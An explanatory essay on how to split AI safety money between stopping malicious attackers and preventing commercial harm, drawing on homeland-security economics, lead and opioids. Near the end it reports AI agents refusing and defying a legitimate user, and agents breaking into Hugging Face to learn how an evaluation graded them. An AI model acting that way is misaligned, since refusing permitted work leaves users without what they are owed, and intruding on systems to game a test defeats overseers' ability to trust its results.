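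The American equivalent changed similarly in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among its priorities. It is much smaller, and Congress provided up to 10 million dollars for it in 2024. Canada promised its own institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

These institutes also do some work on misaligned systems. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund to which companies and other donors also contributed. No government has published how it divides its spending between alignment and threats from attackers.

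Companies probably spend more on safety than donors and governments together, but none publishes a comparable figure. The same team may filter harmful requests, test a model's honesty and reduce its errors. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of the scale. That is a large cost for a company whose main expense is computing, though the monitoring could catch a hostile user as well as a misbehaving AI agent.

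### Why attackers draw attention

People tend to think a harm is bigger when somebody meant it. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had participants read about harms that differed only in intent. In one story, the head of a company made a bad investment that cost his employees money. Some participants read that he had misjudged it, and others that he had lost the money on purpose to make the employees work harder. The second group thought the employees had suffered more.

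The effect also appeared when Ames and Fiske asked participants to estimate the damage in money, a measure that leaves less room for moral feeling. Those who read about a deliberate harm gave higher estimates than those who read about an accidental one that did the same damage. Offering a reward for accurate answers did not remove the difference. Ames and Fiske attributed it to the wish to blame someone, and warned that people may neglect accidental harms that do equal damage.

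The experiments give some reason to be cautious about any ranking of risks based on judgment, including the Delphi study's. But they used short stories and modest losses, so they do not show that specialists misjudge AI.

Companies also have a commercial reason to focus on malicious users rather than on harm from their own products. A company loses very few customers by blocking requests for help with weapons, but it may lose sales to nearly everyone if it makes its chatbot less flattering or encourages people to log off. Strauss and colleagues add that the logs showing harm to users could be used in lawsuits, so the people best placed to study the harm have a reason not to.

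Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest other causes. They think companies put legal duties first and prefer to work on harms that a tester can spot in a single answer, such as a recipe for a weapon. Dependence is harder to spot because it develops over months of harmless-looking conversations. Universities then follow the companies, because the companies have the models, the computers and many of the best researchers. Chalkidis and Søgaard base this list largely on their own impressions, but the point about visibility fits the history of lead.

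The case against the companies is incomplete, because their frameworks also cover misaligned systems. A company is not blaming only outsiders when it warns that its own product might deceive it or that its chief executive might misuse the product. However, these warnings concern future models, and they reduce current sales less than warnings about current models would.

### Work that nobody calls AI safety

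The strongest reply to the complaint that commercial harm is neglected is that other institutions already deal with it. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has a budget of about $7 billion a year, has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The next month, California passed a law requiring operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

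Courts can also make companies pay for harm, as the families who sued over chatbots have tried to do. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for damage from a defective program without proving that its maker was careless. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that AI companies now also face lawsuits over loss of control.

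The usual totals leave out some charitable money. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects jobs, education, democracy and culture. They will give about $100 million a year, nearly a fifth of what the six AI safety donors gave in 2025. The Omidyar Network also helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, so the complaint that research neglects products in use comes partly from people who fund work on AI's effects on society.

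The reply holds better for some products than for others. Medical devices have a regulator, but general chatbots that give medical advice mostly do not. Even Epic's sepsis tool reached hospitals without FDA clearance. Liability usually comes after the harm, and in the opioid epidemic it came about twenty years later.

Institutions outside AI safety also work to stop attackers. The US government's 2025 budget proposal included about 13 billion dollars for cybersecurity in civilian departments alone, more than seven times what the six donors expect to give in 2026. Police forces, intelligence agencies and companies' own security teams add far more. Nobody has estimated how much of this spending, or of the regulators' budgets, addresses harm involving AI, so the split of total spending between threats from attackers and threats from commerce is unknown.

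## How to divide safety spending between attackers and commerce

Where the next million dollars should go depends on the size of each problem and how much of it more money would remove. Neither a complete account of current spending nor the record of past harm is enough to settle this. Heart disease kills far more people than tetanus, but a tetanus vaccination costs little and works almost every time, so a health ministry that divided its budget in proportion to deaths would buy too few vaccines.

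### The marginal rule

Economists use a marginal rule for such choices. Each unit of money goes to the side where it would prevent more expected harm, until the next unit would prevent the same amount on both sides. Suppose that spending x on a problem leaves an expected harm of

H × exp(−kx)

Here H is the harm with no spending, and k measures how quickly spending reduces it. If k is 0.2, each unit of spending removes about 18% of the remaining harm, so the first unit prevents the most. After x units, the next small amount prevents harm at a rate of k × H × exp(−kx) per unit.

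Suppose commerce would cause 90 units of harm and attackers 10, and the budget is 10.

| k for commerce | k for attackers | Spent on commerce | Spent on attackers | Harm left | Harm left after a 9 to 1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 91.4 | 96.6 |

In the first row, the tenth unit spent on commerce still prevents 2.7 units of harm, while the first unit spent on attackers would prevent only 1.8. In the second row, the first unit spent on attackers prevents 3.9, about twice as much as the first unit spent on commerce, but a little more than two units is enough to prevent most of the attackers' harm. In the last row, spending on commerce prevents almost no harm. The tally is 90 to 10 in every row, yet the best division gives everything to commerce in the first row and everything to attackers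 in the last.

When both sides receive something from a budget B, the attackers' side should get

[ln(kₐHₐ ÷ k꜀H꜀) + k꜀B] ÷ (kₐ + k꜀)

where a stands for attackers and c for commerce. In the second row this is (1.02 + 0.2) ÷ 0.52, or about 2.3.

The best split also depends on what others have already spent. In the second row, if governments had put four units into stopping attackers, a donor with ten more should spend all ten on making commerce safer.

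Nobody has measured k for either side of AI safety. The Delphi panel expected precautions to remove more of the risk from competition between companies than of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, but the study did not cover what the precautions would cost. The value of k also varies within commerce. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared about 500 American life-saving measures. The median medical measure cost about 19,000 dollars for each year of life saved, and the median control on toxic substances cost about 2.8 million.

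Politicians often use neither the tally nor the marginal rule. After 2001, the US Congress set up a fund to help states prepare for attacks and emergencies, and divided more than a third of it equally among them, according to *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008). The paper proposes equalising the marginal expected loss across targets instead. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) lists another set of grants, which went to 47 urban areas in 2004. New York faced 52% of the expected property losses and received 7% of the money. Fresno, California, received about 35 dollars for each dollar of expected loss, while New York received 11 cents.

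### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a gas leak, an attacker looks for the weakest point, as the response to airport metal detectors showed. A defence can therefore work perfectly where it is installed and still prevent little harm, so k for attackers may be lower than a test of any one measure suggests. If k for attackers were 0.1 instead of 0.5 in the second row of the table, all the money would go to commerce.

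*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models defence as a game in which the defender spreads money over several sites and the attacker then strikes where he expects to gain most. The defender does best to make the worst possible attack as mild as the budget allows. He spends on the most tempting site until it is no more tempting than the next, and then on both.

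Suppose a successful attack would cause a loss of 100 in a city or 60 in a port. A defender has five units of money, and each unit spent at a site cuts the chance of a successful attack there by 18%. Nine of the last ten attacks hit the port. A defender who treated attacks like storms would spend everything there, and the attacker would move to the undefended city and cause a loss of 100. Powell's approach gives the city 3.8 units and the port 1.2. The expected loss is then 47 at either site, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

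Attackers do not always choose so carefully. Shan and Zhuang compared the losses from wrongly assuming that a terrorist adapts to defences with the losses from wrongly assuming that he does not. Plans that allowed for adaptation generally led to smaller losses, even when the terrorist was much more likely than not to ignore the defences. Powell also considered intelligence and border controls, which protect every site at once, and dangers such as disease, which can come from an attack or from nature.

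In an earlier working paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell argued that the US Department of Homeland Security was misallocating money because it did not treat terrorists as fully strategic. The department's risk analysts relied on a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" multiplies the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage it would do. Tony Cox points out that these factors depend on one another, that scores cannot be added across targets, and that a score does not show how much a given defence would reduce the risk (Cox, 2008, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*).

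A burglary illustrates the first fault. Suppose a guard is off duty on half of all nights and a burglar comes on half of all nights. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of a successful burglary each night. But a burglar who watches the guard comes only when the guard is off duty, so the true chance is 50%. Cox recommended two-level models, like Powell's, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response before choosing a defense.

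Even an accurate forecast can lead a defender to spend money badly if the attacker learns something new afterward. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagined two possible attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. Each would kill a million people. The defender can cut B's toll to 100,000, or cut the toll of both to 200,000. Because B is more likely to succeed, the usual method spends everything on protecting against B. If the attacker could find out beforehand whether B would work, this would save 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against both would save 576,000, because an attacker who learned that B would fail would try A.

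*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) showed that protecting a minor target too heavily can push an attacker towards a more valuable one, so the extra money does harm as well as being wasted. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) found that stronger defence can make an attacker either give up, because success has become less likely, or try harder to compensate.

AI companies face the same problem. If one company tightens its safeguards, some attackers will switch to the cheap open models and illegal resellers that British officials have seen them using. The safeguards still help if these substitutes are less useful to attackers, but the company's count of blocked requests overstates the harm it has prevented.

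### American homeland security after 2001

The closest precedent for a large shift of money towards stopping attackers is American homeland security. Spending was about 25 billion dollars a year before the attacks of September 2001 and rose by about 75 billion over the next decade, according to *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* describes how security rules were largely not subjected to the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies routinely apply to transport and pollution.

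Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, did the sum themselves. They assumed that older defences and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new money removed a further 45% of the original risk, which they considered generous. They then worked out how often attacks would have to succeed without these defences for the new spending to break even:

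attacks a year = cost ÷ (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

For attacks that each cost 100 million dollars, the answer is 75 billion ÷ (100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year.

| Loss from each attack | Example | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million dollars | A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| 5 billion | The London bombings of July 2005 | 33 a year |
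| 200 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| 5 trillion | A nuclear bomb in the middle of New York | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that most of the extra money would have saved more lives elsewhere. They cited an estimate that $2 billion spent on vaccination and nutrition in poor countries could save 1.5 million people.

The main objection concerns the last row. Losses from terrorism have a heavy tail, and Mohtadi and Weber (2021), in *Catastrophe and Rational Policy*, argue that expected cost-benefit analysis fails when the distribution of losses has no average. The figures are sensitive to the worst case. Matthew Bunn's estimate of a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism over a decade is about 3.4% a year, close to the 3.3% implied by one attack in 30 years. On his estimate, the spending could roughly have paid for itself if all such attacks were as costly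 and the money cut that risk by 45%. On the lowest expert estimates, almost all of it was wasted.

Mueller and Stewart make a good case that anyone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, for example by guarding nuclear material, rather than on protecting thousands of ordinary buildings. A heavy tail justifies spending on measures that would stop the extreme event, but those measures may be a small part of what governments buy when they cite that event as the reason.

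Their use of insurance prices is weaker. In 2009 the typical premium for terrorism cover on a 303-million-dollar property was 9,541 dollars, which implies a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. But most insurers had refused to cover terrorism after September 2001, and they returned only when the government agreed to bear part of the largest losses. The premium therefore leaves out much of the risk of extreme losses.

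Fear of attackers can also push people towards an ordinary commercial danger. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) examined what Americans did when they stopped flying after the September 11 attacks. In the last three months of 2001, driving on rural interstate highways was 5.2% higher than a year earlier, compared with a rise of about 1% before the attacks. Fatal crashes stayed above the average of the previous five years for twelve months, then returned to normal. Gigerenzer estimated that 1,595 people died on the roads because they were avoiding planes, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights (256).

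Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* reports that critics of an earlier version thought its design could not test whether people died because they drove instead of flying. National totals do not show that the people who gave up flying were the ones who crashed. Gigerenzer also acknowledged that he could not rule out every other explanation. The timing supports him, but Spain did not follow the same pattern. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, yet road traffic and road deaths fell.

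### Who pays

The calculation so far has assumed a single budget, but companies can be made to pay for preventing the harm their products cause. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test for negligence as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the precaution he skipped would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will therefore apply something like the marginal rule to its own products, without a grant.

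Other laws work in a similar way. Requiring testing before sale makes the seller pay for the evidence, the reverse of what Kehoe achieved for leaded petrol. Compulsory insurance gives insurers a reason to inspect the company, and disclosure rules let customers and investors punish a bad record.

Attackers who are unknown, dead, penniless or employed by a foreign government won't pay for the damage they cause. The public therefore has to pay for defence in advance, though governments can choose which people pay. American air passengers, for example, pay a security fee of $5.60 for each one-way trip. A court could also make an AI company pay for an attack that reasonable safeguards would have stopped, so suppliers could be liable for some deliberate harm by others.

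This suggests that preventing commercial harm requires law more than donations. The history of lead and opioids supports that only in part. Even on the lowest count of deaths, the opioid settlements equal about 2 cents for each dollar of harm. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar due in twenty years is worth 26 cents today, so a drug company that foresaw the full settlements when it made its sales would have valued them at about half a cent for each dollar of harm.

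Liability did even less about leaded petrol, because parents could not show whose exhaust had harmed their children. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued for safety regulation where lawsuits deter poorly, as they do when victims cannot trace the harm, may never sue, or suffer damage greater than the company's assets. Regulation did remove lead from American petrol, but only after decades in which the industry paid for nearly all the research. Independent research in the 1930s would have cost very little compared with the harm that followed. Grants to prevent slow harm may therefore be most useful when they pay for the evidence that a regulator or a court will need.

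Passing laws also takes money for advocacy. The newsletter The Counterfactual argued in 2026 that AI safety research cannot absorb billions of dollars, because the field has only a few thousand people and 30 to 60 grantmakers. It recommended spending on media campaigns and lobbying for legislation. It reported that AI companies spent $105 million lobbying the US government in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety, spent $310,000. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry against one group. The newsletter also did not estimate how much harm a dollar of lobbying would prevent, which is needed to apply the marginal rule.

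### Measures that serve both sides

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm, so nobody has to decide in advance which kind matters more. After the best division in the second row of the table, 80.3 units of harm remain, and the last unit of money spent on either side prevents about 1.5 units. A measure that cut all the remaining harm by 2% for the same price would prevent 1.6. Most of that would be commercial harm, so a shared measure has to reduce commercial harm nearly as well as a specialised one does.

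Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) studied a similar choice in *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*. They modelled a defender who can buy protection against terrorism only, natural disasters only, or both. Spare hospital beds, for example, help after a bombing or an earthquake, while a metal detector helps only against the bombing.

For AI, the main candidates for spending that addresses both attackers and commerce are incident reporting, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A company that must report serious incidents has to record them whether a hacker or a faulty answer caused them. Outside evaluators can test whether a model helps with weapons and whether it flatters people in distress. The logs that reveal a criminal's requests can also show how many users are becoming dependent on a chatbot. Similarly, states used prescription forms to catch people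 who diverted drugs, and the same forms blunted the marketing of OxyContin.

The three measures are much better at catching sudden harm than slow harm. Nobody would have filed an incident report about a child who had lost three IQ points to lead. National surveys revealed that loss by testing the blood of thousands of children. A similar check on AI would have to follow large numbers of users for years and compare them with people who used it less.

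### Measures that conflict

Other measures reduce the risk from one source and increase it from the other. After Bhopal, Congress passed a law in 1986 that gave Americans the right to know which dangerous chemicals local plants held, and a later law required plants to prepare plans for a worst-case leak. After September 2001, the Environmental Protection Agency took those plans off its website because terrorists could use them to choose targets, which made it harder for people living near a plant to learn about the danger. Publishing weaknesses in AI systems creates the same problem, because both customers and attackers can read the reports. Releasing a model for anyone to download lets independent researchers study its effects on users, but the company can then no longer refuse an attacker's requests.

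Officials' attention is limited too. Mueller and Stewart suggested, without giving an estimate, that officials might have prevented some of the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and some ordinary crime, if they had been less preoccupied with terrorism.

A newer argument is that defences against attackers can make AI systems behave badly. In November 2026 simeon_c, in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, blamed strict safeguards for an incident where AI agents defied the writer's co-founder. simeon_c argues that training models to refuse dangerous requests, however cleverly disguised, makes them suspicious of anything close to a forbidden subject, and that this suspicion leads them to disobey legitimate users. The post recommends removing most safeguards against hacking. For biology, it recommends keeping the separate filters that block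 dangerous requests but dropping the training that makes the model refuse.

The idea is plausible but untested. It rests mainly on one incident, and simeon_c proposed experiments that could check it, such as measuring whether models misbehave more as a task gets closer to hacking. The post also notes that recent incidents cluster around hacking, but that could also be because testers give agents the tools and freedom to break into things mostly when they are testing hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them, which looks more like cheating on an exam than fear of a forbidden subject. If the experiments supported the idea, some safeguards would cost more, and k for attackers would fall.

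### Three ways to split the money

The best case for spending public and charitable money mostly on stopping attackers begins with the fact that courts and regulators can make companies pay for ordinary harm, however slowly, but can't make attackers pay. AI may also remove the shortage of skill that stopped Aum, and one successful attack could outweigh decades of smaller harm. An attack has many necessary steps, so cutting the chance of success at one step from 50% to 5% makes the whole attack ten times less likely to succeed. This case depends on finding steps that attackers cannot avoid, such as ordering custom DNA from the few firms that sell it. Spending the same money to protect thousands of possible targets would probably repeat the poor returns that Mueller and Stewart found.

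Spending mostly on commerce makes sense if the neglected side offers the most safety per dollar. Governments already spend billions on cybersecurity and policing, while only one of the six large AI safety donors names harm from products in normal use. Blocking a commercial harm does not shift it to another target, as blocking an attacker can, although a company may look for a loophole. Early, independent research on what chatbots do to their users would cost little, and it could shorten delays like those that let lead and opioids do most of their damage. The case weakens if legislators ignore the research, because evidence does not change sales unless it leads to a rule or a lawsuit.

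A budget mostly for shared measures, such as evaluators, incident records and long studies of users, suits someone who does not trust any estimate of H or k. They would lose a great deal by guessing wrong between the first and last rows of the table, and less by paying for shared measures, which would also improve the next estimate. These measures help when nobody yet knows whether a disaster was an attack or an accident, as with Covid. But a law could require AI companies to pay for most of them, as drug companies pay for trials. Donors would then do best to pay for the parts that companies should not control, including choosing the tests, analysing the data and publishing the results.
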